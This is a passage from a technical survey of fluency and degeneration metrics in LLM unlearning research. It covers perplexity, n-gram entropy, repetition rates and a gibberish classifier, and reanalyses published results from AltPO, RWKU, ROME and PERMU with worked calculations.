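The fluency numbers are presumably average losses, meaning log perplexities. They can't all be perplexities, because the original Llama 2 scores 0.799 and a perplexity is never below 1. If they are average losses, 0.799 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.2, 1.509 to 4.5 and 2.655 to 14. The models rank in the same order either way.

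By these scores, gradient ascent with mismatch made OPT-1.3B's output more fluent and more diverse than it was before unlearning. The fluency comparison should have favoured the original model, because it was scoring its own text. Despite these scores, of the seven answers to harmful prompts that the paper prints for the unlearned model, five contain only whitespace, one is the single word "I", and one responds to a question about stealing money with text about the size of the solar system.

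The high diversity may come from very short answers, since a one-token answer is 100% unique. The NM rule may also have narrowly missed this model. If the rule counts answers and the printed ones are typical, five answers in seven is 71%, below the 80% limit.

The fixed refusal, "I can't assist it.", scores 1.418. The fluency score therefore barely distinguishes a model that refuses in a readable sentence from one that outputs mostly blanks. The model trained on human preferences has the worst score in the table, perhaps because the original model assigns low probability to its new style of answer.

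The rule fails in a different way on Llama 2 after gradient ascent. Six of the model's seven printed answers to harmful prompts fall into a run of letters like "textttexttt". About 60% of those characters are "t", so the run stays below the 80% limit even though it is an obvious loop. The model's diversity score of 0.953 is the highest in the table, possibly because the diversity count splits text at spaces and so treats a run without spaces as one long, unique word. Fluency did get worse, from 0.799 to 1.288, but the baseline was unusually low because the original Llama 2 was itself repetitive. One of its printed answers makes the same accusation against a politician three times.

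Mekala and colleagues tried reference-model perplexity a year later but replaced it with a gibberish classifier. They explain in a footnote to the AltPO paper that the score isn't robust to greedy decoding because it gives high probabilities to repetitive nonsense. The footnote gives no figures, but the link to greedy decoding fits other evidence. A model can't leave a loop by chance under greedy decoding, and *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that repetition reinforces itself strongly under this method and that random sampling weakens the effect.

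### Possible remedies

In Yao and colleagues' own results, a diversity threshold of 0.5 correctly flags OPT-1.3B after plain gradient ascent. However, it passes the mostly blank answers, which score 0.832, and the "textttexttt" answers, which score 0.953, and it flags the original Llama 2. The NM rule is a stricter version of the same idea and catches even less. In "Liter Liter Liter", no character makes up much more than a sixth of the text, so under this rule the perplexity of a long loop of this kind would count as meaningful.

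Researchers who work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, often report entropy alongside perplexity. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) justify this in *ConvergeFlow* with the same identity that Franca and Tong use, in which lower entropy alone reduces perplexity. Their entropy score measures how evenly a text is spread over its different tokens, and their target is 5.44, the entropy of human web text. At that entropy, their model has a perplexity of 33.17 under GPT-2 Large, while an earlier model, LangFlow, has 60.09 at an entropy of 5.43. Comparing models at nearly equal entropy prevents one from getting a better perplexity score through repetition, and it rules out a pure word loop, which has an entropy of zero.

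The method needs some adjustment for unlearning. The texts in *ConvergeFlow* are 1,024 tokens long, and a text of $n$ tokens can't have an entropy above $\ln n$ nats. An answer needs at least 230 tokens to reach 5.44 nats, so the target for short answers has to come from normal answers of about the same length. Even then, this kind of entropy doesn't detect a short sentence repeated in a loop. "Her father is a teacher." has six different tokens, counting the full stop, and an entropy of 1.79 nats. Repeating the sentence doubles every token's count, so the entropy stays the same.

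If good text has a perplexity close to that of human text, an evaluation can flag values that are too low as well as too high. Zhang and colleagues set a similar limit in their study of the likelihood trap, discarding every generated text above a certain probability. They placed the cutoff where human ratings began to fall, and it excluded less than 0.5% of what the model would normally write. For unlearning, evaluators could use a retain model's answers to set both limits. In the illustrative table at the start of this section, limits of 4 and 40 would flag the word loop and the word salad and pass the normal sentence.

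A minimum perplexity high enough to flag OPT-1.3B's mostly blank answers would also flag the fixed refusal, which scored slightly lower. Stock phrases are predictable even when the model works properly. A score below the minimum is therefore a reason to read some of the answers, but it doesn't prove that the model is broken.

A bigger weakness of two-sided limits is that one output can contain both kinds of damage. The real word loop from TOFU begins with a garbled sentence, "The full name of the, is Jad Ambro", before "Liter" starts to repeat. Suppose that each "Liter" is one token, that the first 13 tokens have a total loss of 61 nats, and that every later token adds 0.02. At 16 tokens, roughly the length of the printed output, the perplexity is about 45. At 25 tokens it is about 12, the same as for a normal sentence, and at 200 tokens it is 1.4. The answer is equally broken at all three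 lengths, but it passes at 25 tokens.

The probabilities that the reference model has already computed for each token would reveal the problem. Holtzman and colleagues observed that human text rarely stays highly probable for many tokens in a row, whereas looping text does so indefinitely. An evaluation could therefore look for long runs of tokens with probabilities close to 1, no matter how improbable the start of the answer was. This check would also flag some legitimate copying, such as an answer that repeats a long question word for word.

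## Counting repetition with n-gram entropy and related rates

A program can also count repetition directly, without a second language model to judge how probable the text is. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. "Her father is a teacher" contains four bigrams (runs of two), such as "Her father" and "father is", and three trigrams (runs of three).

The simplest measure is the share of unique tokens, which is the number of different tokens divided by the total number. Yao and colleagues' diversity score is one example. This share is hard to interpret for long texts because ordinary prose keeps reusing words. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reports that 49% of the words in human text had already appeared within the preceding 128 words.

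Longer runs rarely recur in good writing, so Welleck and colleagues counted those instead. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, write out their repetition rate as:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The usual choice is n = 4. A text with no repeated n-grams has a rate of 0, and a long loop has a rate just below 1. Welleck and colleagues had a conventionally trained model continue human-written openings with greedy decoding, and 43% of the n-grams in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Because human text repeats so little, even a moderate rate is a warning sign.

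Both measures ignore how often each n-gram occurs. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, give the example of two texts of 100 tokens that use only the tokens A and B. One has 50 of each, and the other has a single A and 99 Bs. The share of unique tokens is 0.02 in both cases, although the second text is much closer to a loop. They therefore proposed n-gram entropy:

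$$H_n = -\sum_k f_n(k)\,\log_2 f_n(k)$$

Here $f_n(k)$ is the fraction of the text's n-grams that are $k$. The first text has a token entropy of 1 bit and the second 0.08 bits. A text that uses $2^H$ different n-grams equally often has an entropy of $H$ bits.

Unlearning papers usually combine bigrams and trigrams into one score and call it fluency. With the weights that best fit the published values, the score is:

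$$F = \tfrac{1}{3}H_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}H_3$$

### The five example outputs

The table gives these measures for the five example outputs. The text is split at spaces, full stops and commas count as separate tokens, and "The" and "the" count as different tokens. The last column is the combined score $F$.

| Output | Tokens | Share of unique tokens | Repetition rate (n = 4) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
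| Word loop | 15 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 3.05 |
| Sentence loop | 12 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.53 |
| Word salad | 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.87 |
| Fluent false answer | 15 | 0.87 | 0 | 3.69 |
| Short refusal | 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.87 |

The repetition rate separates the two loops from the other three outputs, but entropy does not, because the word loop has higher entropy than the refusal. The word salad and the refusal get the same score on every measure because each has nine tokens and no repeats. Shuffling the refusal's words would not change any of its scores.

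The measure does not detect word salad, which matters if someone optimises it. Lagutin and colleagues used one minus the repetition rate as a training reward, and word salad would receive almost the full reward. They alternated this training with ordinary language-model training and also checked perplexity.

The printed loops are short, but a broken model often continues until it reaches its length limit. The next table therefore compares 100-token texts with a clean 10-token answer.

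| Text | Repetition rate (n = 4) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word, 100 times | 0.99 | 0 |
| The word loop above, continued to 100 tokens | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| "Her father is a teacher." repeated to 100 tokens | 0.94 | 2.58 |
| A sentence of 16 different tokens, repeated to 100 tokens | 0.84 | 4.00 |
| Word salad of 100 tokens with no repeats | 0 | 6.62 |
| A clean answer of 10 tokens with no repeats | 0 | 3.06 |

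Entropy works well on the long word loop, where perplexity is most wrong. The continued loop's entropy drops from 3.05 bits to 0.73, and a loop of a single word gets the lowest possible score. But the word salad scores more than twice as high as the clean answer, and the looped 16-token sentence also scores higher than the clean answer.

Extra copies of a sentence don't lower n-gram entropy, just as they don't lower the token entropy used for diffusion models. Counting longer n-grams doesn't help, because a looped sentence of $p$ different tokens contains $p$ different bigrams and $p$ different trigrams, all about equally common, so the entropy settles at $\log_2 p$. Repetition can even raise the score. A single copy of "Her father is a teacher." scores 2.11 bits, while the loop scores 2.58 bits, because the joins between copies add n-grams such as "teacher. Her".

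The repetition rate also misses some loops. The unlearned model that repeated "crefactor" with rising numbers may be an example. If the word and the number alternate as separate tokens, the changing numbers make every bigram and longer n-gram unique, so the repetition rate is 0 and the combined entropy is at its maximum. The share of unique tokens would be about half, which would hint at the repetition.

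### Why length sets the ceiling

The length limit on token entropy has an equivalent for n-grams. A text of $N$ tokens contains $N - n + 1$ of them, so:

$$H_n \le \log_2(N - n + 1)$$

The maximum combined score is 3.1 bits for a text of 10 tokens, 5.6 for 50, 6.6 for 100 and 7.6 for 200. Each doubling of the length adds about one bit. A 100-token text has to be very repetitive to score as low as 3.1, but a 10-token answer cannot score higher, however well written it is.

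One fix is to divide the score by the maximum possible for a text of that length. The refusal then gets 1.00, the fluent false answer 0.99, the word loop 0.82 and the sentence loop 0.75. If the two loops continue to 100 tokens, their scores fall to 0.11 and 0.39. This puts the loops below the fluent answers, but the word salad still gets 1.00. Long normal texts also score slightly lower because phrases like "of the" recur, so scores should be compared with those of normal answers of similar length.

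Another fix is to score only the first N tokens of every output. This works if all the outputs are long. If one of them is a nine-token refusal, every output has to be cut to nine tokens, which removes the repetition from the example word loop because the first "Liter" is the tenth token. The word loop, the word salad, the false answer and the refusal then all get the same score, 2.87. A fixed-length evaluation therefore needs a separate way to handle short answers.

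The repetition rate is less sensitive to text length, because a text with no repeated 4-grams scores 0 whether it has ten tokens or a thousand. The rate can take only a few values for very short answers, and an answer of fewer than four tokens has no 4-grams to count.

### From chatbots to model editing

N-gram entropy began as a measure of variety in chatbot replies. Conversational models tended to give safe, bland answers, so Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether their method produced more varied ones. On Reddit data, 4-gram entropy was 9.57 for human replies, 8.13 for their best model and 6.81 for a basic model.

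These values can't describe single replies, even though the paper defines the measure "for a given sentence". The longest sentence in the data had 53 tokens, so it could contain at most 50 4-grams and have an entropy of at most 5.6 bits. The calculation presumably pooled all 2,000 test replies. A model that answers every message with "I don't know" would score poorly on this pooled measure, even though each reply is well-formed. Later papers instead apply the same formula to individual answers and interpret the result as fluency.

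N-gram entropy became a measure of fluency in research on model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduces the editing method ROME and tests it with false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. To check for damage, the paper measures a weighted average of bigram and trigram entropy in the edited model's output, which drops when the text is repetitive.

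The unedited GPT-2 XL model scores 626.6. This must be the entropy multiplied by 100, since 626.6 bits would require more distinct n-grams than any text could contain. An entropy of 6.27 bits corresponds to about 77 equally common n-grams, which is plausible for a passage of around 100 tokens.

The weights are less clear. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), a later editing paper, describes the metric as a sum with weights of 2/3 for bigrams and 4/3 for trigrams. These weights add up to 2, so the sum would be about twice the average that the ROME paper describes. Published values fit the average better. In the unlearning benchmark RWKU, for example, Llama 3 scores 7.06 bits on general instructions. If that were the doubled sum, the typical entropy would be 3.53 bits, which a 14-token answer without repeats already reaches, and answers to general instructions are usually much longer. The calculation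 probably multiplies the two entropies by 2/3 and 4/3 and then averages the results, which gives effective weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The exact split matters little because the two entropies are nearly equal in most texts.

The ROME paper's results show where the metric works best and one case where it fails. The table gives part of the comparison on GPT-2 XL.

| Editing method | Entropy × 100 |
|---|---|
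| None | 626.6 |
| ROME | 621.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 621.4 |
| Knowledge Editor | 586.6 |
| Knowledge Editor, trained on the paper's own kind of data | 383.0 |

A score of 383.0 corresponds to only about 14 equally common n-grams. Plain fine-tuning caused a similar drop in the larger GPT-J, from 621.8 to 387.8. Drops this large are obvious without reading the outputs. Degeneration is less obvious from the score of the standard Knowledge Editor, whose average is just 6% below the original model's, even though its printed sample about Pierre Curie ends in "medicine medicine medicine".

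The failure concerns the methods in the second and third rows, whose scores differ by half a point. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from these two methods after edits to 50 facts and were 1.3 times less likely to pick ROME's text as the more fluent one. The paper concludes that ROME causes some loss of fluency that the automatic metrics do not detect.

### Fluency scores on RWKU

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) brought the same score to unlearning research. In this benchmark, a model must forget one or more of 200 famous people. Fluency is measured on general instructions from the AlpacaEval test, so the score does not cover answers about the forgotten person. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over 100 people, when the methods could change all of its weights. Factuality is the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

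| Method | Fluency (entropy × 100) | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 705.8 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 705.1 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 712.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO, which rewards invented descriptions of the person | 725.9 | 25.8 |
| Rejection tuning, which teaches "I do not know the answer." | 588.1 | 59.3 |

If the score measured fluency, DPO would have improved the model's writing and rejection tuning would have damaged it badly. Jin and colleagues suggest that training on refusals may harm the model's ability to generate text, but shorter answers could produce the same 1.18-bit drop. Answers a little under half as long would lose that much without repeating anything. Refusing some of the general instructions would also be enough. "I do not know the answer." scores 2.41 bits, or 241 on this scale, so if a quarter of the answers turned into that sentence and the rest stayed the same, the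 average would fall to about 590. The model would then refuse too often, but its sentences would still be fluent.

The results for a second model, Phi-3 Mini, change much less, staying between 691.5 and 712.7. Its starting value of 705.8 is exactly the same as the first model's, which is either a coincidence or a copying error.

Later papers use the same metric but don't always scale it the same way. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, multiply it by 100, as Jin and colleagues do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, report values consistent with unscaled bits.

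| Evaluation | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Apparent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 705.8 | 588.1 to 725.9 | Bits × 100 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 724.7 | 703.7 to 722.5 | Bits × 100 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 644.7 | 540.7 to 671.6 | Bits × 100 |
| Li and colleagues | 6.2993 | 6.2556 to 6.3930 | Bits |

Scores of 6.3 in one paper and 630 in another are therefore equivalent. A score of 800 would be 8 bits, which is possible only for texts of at least 258 tokens. Even on a common scale, the starting values for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 differ by almost a whole bit. A model that gives shorter answers has a lower maximum possible score, so this difference does not show that Gemma 2 writes worse than Llama 3.1.

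Li and colleagues combined four unlearning methods with four ways of building the training data. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the unlearned model scored higher than the original. A version of NPO had the highest score, 6.3930, although its factuality fell from 0.41 to 0.15. But all 16 scores are within 0.1 bits of the original model's, and answers 7% longer could account for a difference of that size. At most, these scores show that none of the models fell into widespread looping on general instructions.

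The entropy score may have detected real degeneration in Gemma. When Yamashita and colleagues applied gradient ascent to only the name of the person to be forgotten, the entropy score fell from 644.7 to 540.7. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, barely moved, from 72.8% to 72.6%, but the score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 33.9 to 24.5. Those tasks require the model to write out its reasoning, so looping or truncated text could lower both the reasoning and entropy scores. However, the entropy score would also fall by about one bit if the model's answers became half as long, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

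*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, September 2026) provides more direct evidence that length matters. Balbastre and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 models forget people from RWKU, and compared rewards. In the 3-billion-parameter model, median fluency was 6.168 with a reward for refusing and 7.050 with a reward that penalised refusing. They link lower fluency to shorter or more conservative answers, and their training curves show that the refusal reward generally led to fewer generated tokens.

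A language model also checked answers to new questions about the forgotten people. In the median case, the model with the lower fluency score refused or avoided every question and revealed nothing, while the one with the higher score revealed information about the person in 45% of its answers. An evaluator who chose between them by fluency score would therefore pick the model that still reveals information about the person.

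### The fluency gain reported for PERMU

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measure the same weighted entropy on both the forget questions and other questions. Their unlearning method, PERMU, adds noise to the model's internal representation of a person's name and trains the model towards the resulting, less informed predictions. On ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, PERMU has an average fluency of 0.55, compared with 0.40 for the best of the other methods, which the paper describes as a 37.5% improvement.

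The averages combine very different scores on five groups of questions. On questions about real authors, PERMU and most of the other methods score 0.10. An answer with only a first name and a surname has one bigram and no trigrams, so its entropy is 0, the same as for a single word repeated endlessly. These models were fine-tuned on short answers, so a score near zero is normal for them.

Almost all of PERMU's gain comes from the forget questions and their rephrased versions, where it scores 1.00 and 0.98 and the other methods score around 0.5. These answers are so short that small changes in length have a large effect on the score. An answer of three different tokens scores 0.33 bits, and one of four different tokens scores 1.20. One extra word per answer could therefore explain the whole improvement, so the higher score is poor evidence of better writing.

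On TOFU, where answers are full sentences, the scores are higher and closer together. PERMU averages 4.65 bits, and the next-best methods average 4.37. On the forget questions, PERMU scores 4.72, the same as three other methods. The lowest score there, 3.37, comes from a method that trains the model to say it does not know the answer, which is again consistent with shorter answers scoring lower.

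Wang and colleagues also print two TOFU answers to illustrate PERMU's better quality. The question asks for the first book by Hina Ameen, one of TOFU's fictitious authors. PERMU's model answers, "The maiden book of Hina was 'A Touch of Innocence'." A model unlearned with gradient ascent begins with "The maiden book of Hina Ameermunger" and then states twice that "Hina Ameer's maiden book is 'Ameermunger".

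The paper does not give separate scores for these answers, but they can be calculated from the formula. With tokens counted as in the five example outputs, the clean answer has 11 tokens and scores 3.22 bits, and the broken one has 19 tokens and scores 3.68. The broken answer scores higher because it is longer. Dividing each score by the maximum possible for its length reverses the order, giving 1.00 for the clean answer and 0.89 for the broken one. The repetition rate also ranks them correctly, at 0 for the clean answer and 0.125 for the broken one.

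## Gibberish classifiers

A gibberish classifier is a small model, trained on labelled examples of clean and broken text, that outputs the probability that a new text is clean. In principle, it can recognise word salad even when every word is different, whereas n-gram counts can't separate such text from a good sentence because neither contains repetition.

Several unlearning evaluations use the same gibberish classifier, *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457*, which Madhur Jindal published on Hugging Face in 2021. It is a version of DistilBERT, a compact model that processes a whole text at once and assigns it to a category. It takes little compute to run because it has 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the 7-billion-parameter models whose output it often scores.

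Jindal built this gibberish classifier for a different purpose than detecting degeneration after unlearning: according to its Hugging Face model card, it screens the English text people type into chatbots. The card defines four classes and gives an example of each.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the individual words have no meaning | dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd djksdnfkff swq |
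| Word salad | The words have meanings, but the phrase doesn't | 22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai |
| Mild gibberish | Errors of grammar or word choice stop the sentence from making sense | Madhur study in a teacher |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | I love this website |

The classifier gives each text four probabilities that add up to one. In a sample output from GitCode's *Gibberish Detector on Ascend NPU*, which documents a version for a different kind of chip, "I love machine learning!" scores 0.9985 for clean, 0.0012 for mild gibberish and 0.0003 for the other two classes combined.

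### What the 97.36% accuracy covers

The model card reports 97.36% accuracy on validation data, which was not used in training. This shows the classifier is good at sorting text that resembles its training examples, but an unlearned model's answers can look quite different from those examples.

The card's examples are four to six words long, while an answer may be several paragraphs long and become garbled halfway through. The classifier produces only one set of probabilities for the whole text, and it is unclear from the card which class should apply to nine good sentences followed by a garbled one. None of the four definitions mentions repetition, so it is also unclear which class "Liter Liter Liter" belongs to.

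When broken answers are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged answers are fine. If the classifier keeps its 2.64% error rate on an unlearned model's output, and 4 of 400 answers are broken, it would probably flag all four, but also about 10 of the 396 good ones.

Accuracy also depends only on which class gets the highest probability, whereas Text Cleanness, the score that unlearning papers use, averages the probabilities. If a clean answer gets a clean probability of 0.51, the classifier has labelled it correctly, but the answer still lowers the average.

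The length limit is less certain. According to GitCode's notes, the maximum length in training was 64 tokens, and the model cuts off anything longer. The notes recommend shorter inputs. A configuration file on Hugging Face for what appears to be a copy of the classifier allows 512 positions. Both figures may be right, since a model can accept longer texts than it was trained on. The model card doesn't list a limit.

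The difference is probably small for TOFU's short answers, but it would matter a lot for the 500-token outputs in Gandikota and colleagues' evaluation of ELM. A 64-token limit would cut such a text to its first 13%, so a loop that began at token 100 would not affect the score. Papers that use the classifier on long outputs should therefore report where they cut the text.

### Text Cleanness and Forget Utility

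Mekala and colleagues introduced the classifier as an unlearning metric in their AltPO paper. Text Cleanness is its clean probability, averaged over the model's answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to $N$ forget prompts:

$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{\text{clean}}(y_j)$$

They call the quantity the non-gibberish probability, which doesn't make clear whether mild gibberish counts as gibberish. The model card suggests merging classes to suit the task, and in its example mild gibberish counts as not gibberish. An answer with probabilities of 0.6 for clean and 0.3 for mild gibberish would score 0.6 if only the clean class counts and 0.9 if both do. The name Text Cleanness suggests that only the clean class counts.

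The classifier takes only the answer as input, so it can't check whether the answer fits the question. Mekala and colleagues check this with Forget Utility, the share of answers that the language model GPT-4o mini scores 1 rather than 0. The model receives the question and the answer, explains its reasoning and gives a score. Nonsensical text scores 0, as do answers that contradict the question or change the person's name. In one of the prompt's examples, a reply about "Barry Clarkess" fails because the question was about Barry Clark. Invented facts and coherent refusals score 1.

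The table applies both sets of definitions to the five example outputs. The entries are predictions from the definitions, not measured scores.

| Output | Closest class on the model card | Judge's score under the prompt's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Word loop | Unclear | 0 |
| Sentence loop | Clean, taken sentence by sentence | Probably 1, since no rule mentions repetition |
| Word salad | Word salad, with some noise such as "bHs" | 0 |
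| Fluent false answer | Clean | 1 |
| Short refusal | Clean | 1 |

Mekala and colleagues suggest average Text Cleanness as a less compute-intensive substitute for Forget Utility, though they note that it doesn't penalise inconsistent answers.

### The AltPO experiment

The experiment used a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on TOFU. The forget sets covered 1%, 5% and 10% of its authors, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. Mekala and colleagues compared AltPO with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and IdkPO, which trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know" over the true answer. They ran each method with three random seeds and generated the answers by greedy decoding.

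They also searched for the best training settings for each method, but chose the settings by forget quality and model utility. Neither score uses text generated for forget prompts, so the chosen settings may not be the ones that produce each method's best writing.

| Model | TC, 1% | FU, 1% | TC, 5% | FU, 5% | TC, 10% | FU, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
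| Retain model | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| IdkPO | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Text Cleanness (TC) and Forget Utility (FU) are both low when damage is severe. On the 10% split, GradDiff, whose printed sample is the "Liter" loop, scores 0.16 on TC and 0.01 on FU. This suggests that the classifier recognises at least some loops of real words, even though its class definitions don't mention them.

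Text Cleanness and Forget Utility rank NPO and IdkPO in opposite orders on the 10% split. NPO has slightly higher Text Cleanness (0.72 versus 0.68) but less than a third of IdkPO's Forget Utility (0.20 versus 0.65). The difference in Text Cleanness is no larger than IdkPO's standard deviation across seeds (0.04, compared with 0.02 for NPO), so it is safer to conclude that the classifier's scores don't separate the two methods, while the judge's scores differ widely.

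The averages also reveal how clean the failed answers look to the classifier. The judge failed 80% of NPO's answers. Even if the other 20% all had a perfect clean probability of 1, the failed ones would need an average of at least 0.65 to bring the overall average to 0.72:

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.65$$

For IdkPO, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.09. The classifier may reject most of IdkPO's failed answers, such as the printed sample "hh alloof. hopefully."

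On the 1% split, NPO's Text Cleanness is 0.95, slightly above the retain model's, yet the judge failed 35% of its answers. The failed answers must therefore average at least 0.86. Many of them were probably well-formed sentences that contradicted the question or changed a name. This can't be confirmed from the scores, because Forget Utility combines incoherence and inconsistency into one number. Mekala and colleagues give this explanation for AltPO, which they say never produced nonsense but sometimes altered names slightly.

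The judge also makes mistakes. The model before unlearning reproduces TOFU's reference answers almost word for word, yet the judge fails it on 10% of the questions in the 1% split.

Gradient ascent's text scores on the 10% split are oddly close to the retain model's. Its forget quality was only $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, so it failed the forgetting test, and its model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.35. The damage therefore showed up on questions about other subjects, which neither text score covers.

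Mekala and colleagues repeated the 10% experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. NPO scored 0.41 on Text Cleanness and 0.26 on Forget Utility, while IdkPO scored 0.46 and 0.63. Both measures now rank IdkPO higher, but the classifier still shows a much smaller difference than the judge. NPO's Text Cleanness varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

### Ablations and a conflicting value

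The ablations changed or removed parts of AltPO on the 10% split with Llama 2. The table uses the values from the paper's appendix.

| Version | Forget quality | TC | FU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on invented answers only | $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| AltPO without suppression of the true answer | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary training on invented answers, plus gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
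| Full AltPO | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The first two versions produce good text but fail the forgetting test. Adding gradient ascent causes enough forgetting to pass but roughly halves both text scores. The classifier and judge scores are close for these three versions. They differ more for full AltPO, which is consistent with the remaining errors being mostly changed names.

Some Forget Utility values in the main text's ablation table differ from those reported elsewhere in the paper. NPO scores 0.52 in the ablation table but 0.20 in the main results table and the appendix, although its forget quality and model utility are the same in all three. Ordinary training on invented answers scores 0.87 instead of 0.97. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

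If 0.52 is correct, NPO would still have lower Forget Utility than IdkPO, but by 0.13 instead of 0.45. The minimum possible average cleanness of NPO's failed answers would fall from 0.65 to 0.42. The disagreement between the classifier and the judge would then be smaller, but the two measures would still rank NPO and IdkPO in opposite order.

### Cleanness Indistinguishability

An average can hide differences between models. A Text Cleanness of 0.72 could mean that 72% of the answers are perfect and the rest are gibberish, or that every answer is slightly odd. Mekala and colleagues therefore also compare the whole distribution of scores with the retain model's:

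$$\text{CI} = p\text{-value of } \text{KS}\big(\text{TC}_{\text{unlearned}},\ \text{TC}_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Cleanness Indistinguishability (CI) uses the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and 0.05 threshold as TOFU's forget quality, but compares classifier scores instead of Truth Ratios. Mekala and colleagues treat CI as a measure of privacy because gibberish can reveal what a developer tried to remove.

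| Model | 1% (40 questions) | 5% (200 questions) | 10% (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.0 | 0.052 | 0.00017 |
| Gradient ascent | $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-51}$ | 0.0032 |
| GradDiff | $5.9 \times 10^{-20}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-150}$ |
| NPO | 0.44 | $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| IdkPO | $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-26}$ |
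| AltPO | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On Llama 2, AltPO is the only method that passes on all three splits. It didn't pass on Llama 3.2, where its CI was 0.000028 and its Text Cleanness was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the retain model. Mekala and colleagues nevertheless write that all the trends from Llama 2 hold on the newer model.

The first row looks strange. The model before unlearning writes good answers, and the judge passes all of them on the 10% split, but the test rejects the model on that split. On the 1% split, the same model gets the highest possible p-value.

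This is partly because the test responds to any difference in classifier scores, whether or not the text is broken. The original model repeats the answers from its training data, while the retain model has to invent some. Both write clean but different sentences, with average scores of 0.93 and 0.96.

The results differ between the splits mostly because the splits have different numbers of questions. With more questions, the test can reject the null hypothesis on a smaller gap between the two distributions. The gaps in the next table are calculated from the published p-values and the test's exact formula.

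| Questions | p-value before unlearning | Gap that this implies | Smallest gap that the test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | At most 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.135 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.00017 | About 0.15 | 0.098 |

The 5% and 10% splits have nearly the same gap, but the test rejects the original model only on the 10% split. With 40 questions, a gap of 0.15 would have given a p-value of about 0.77, so the original model would have passed easily. The gap on the 1% split was also smaller, so the number of questions doesn't explain everything. Two independent samples of 40 scores from the same source typically differ by almost 0.2. The gap was probably below this because both models answered the same questions, while the test assumes the two sets of scores are independent.

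A pass on the 1% split is therefore weak evidence that a model writes normally. If 12 of a model's 40 answers turned into gibberish and the other 28 scored the same as the retain model's, the gap would be 0.30 and the model would still pass.

The test can also reject a model that writes no nonsense. IdkPO on the 1% split has a Text Cleanness of 0.95 and a perfect Forget Utility, but its CI of $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ implies a gap of 0.55. Refusals with similar wording probably get similar scores. If all 40 refusals scored 0.95, while 22 of the retain model's answers scored 0.98 and the other 18 scored 0.89, the averages would be 0.95 and 0.94, but the largest gap would be 0.55. An outsider might well notice that the model refuses every question about two particular authors, so the rejection could be useful for privacy, but it isn't evidence of degeneration.

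P-values from different splits don't show which method did more damage. IdkPO's p-value on the 10% split is about four million times smaller than GradDiff's on the 1% split, but its gap is also smaller, at roughly 0.38 compared with roughly 0.95. Reporting the gap alongside the p-value would make this clear.

### Loops and other languages in a multimodal study

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied the classifier to LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Most of their experiments use MLLMU, a benchmark with 500 fictional characters and 153 public figures. Their GIB score is the average probability the classifier assigns to the clean class, as a percentage, so a high score means little gibberish.

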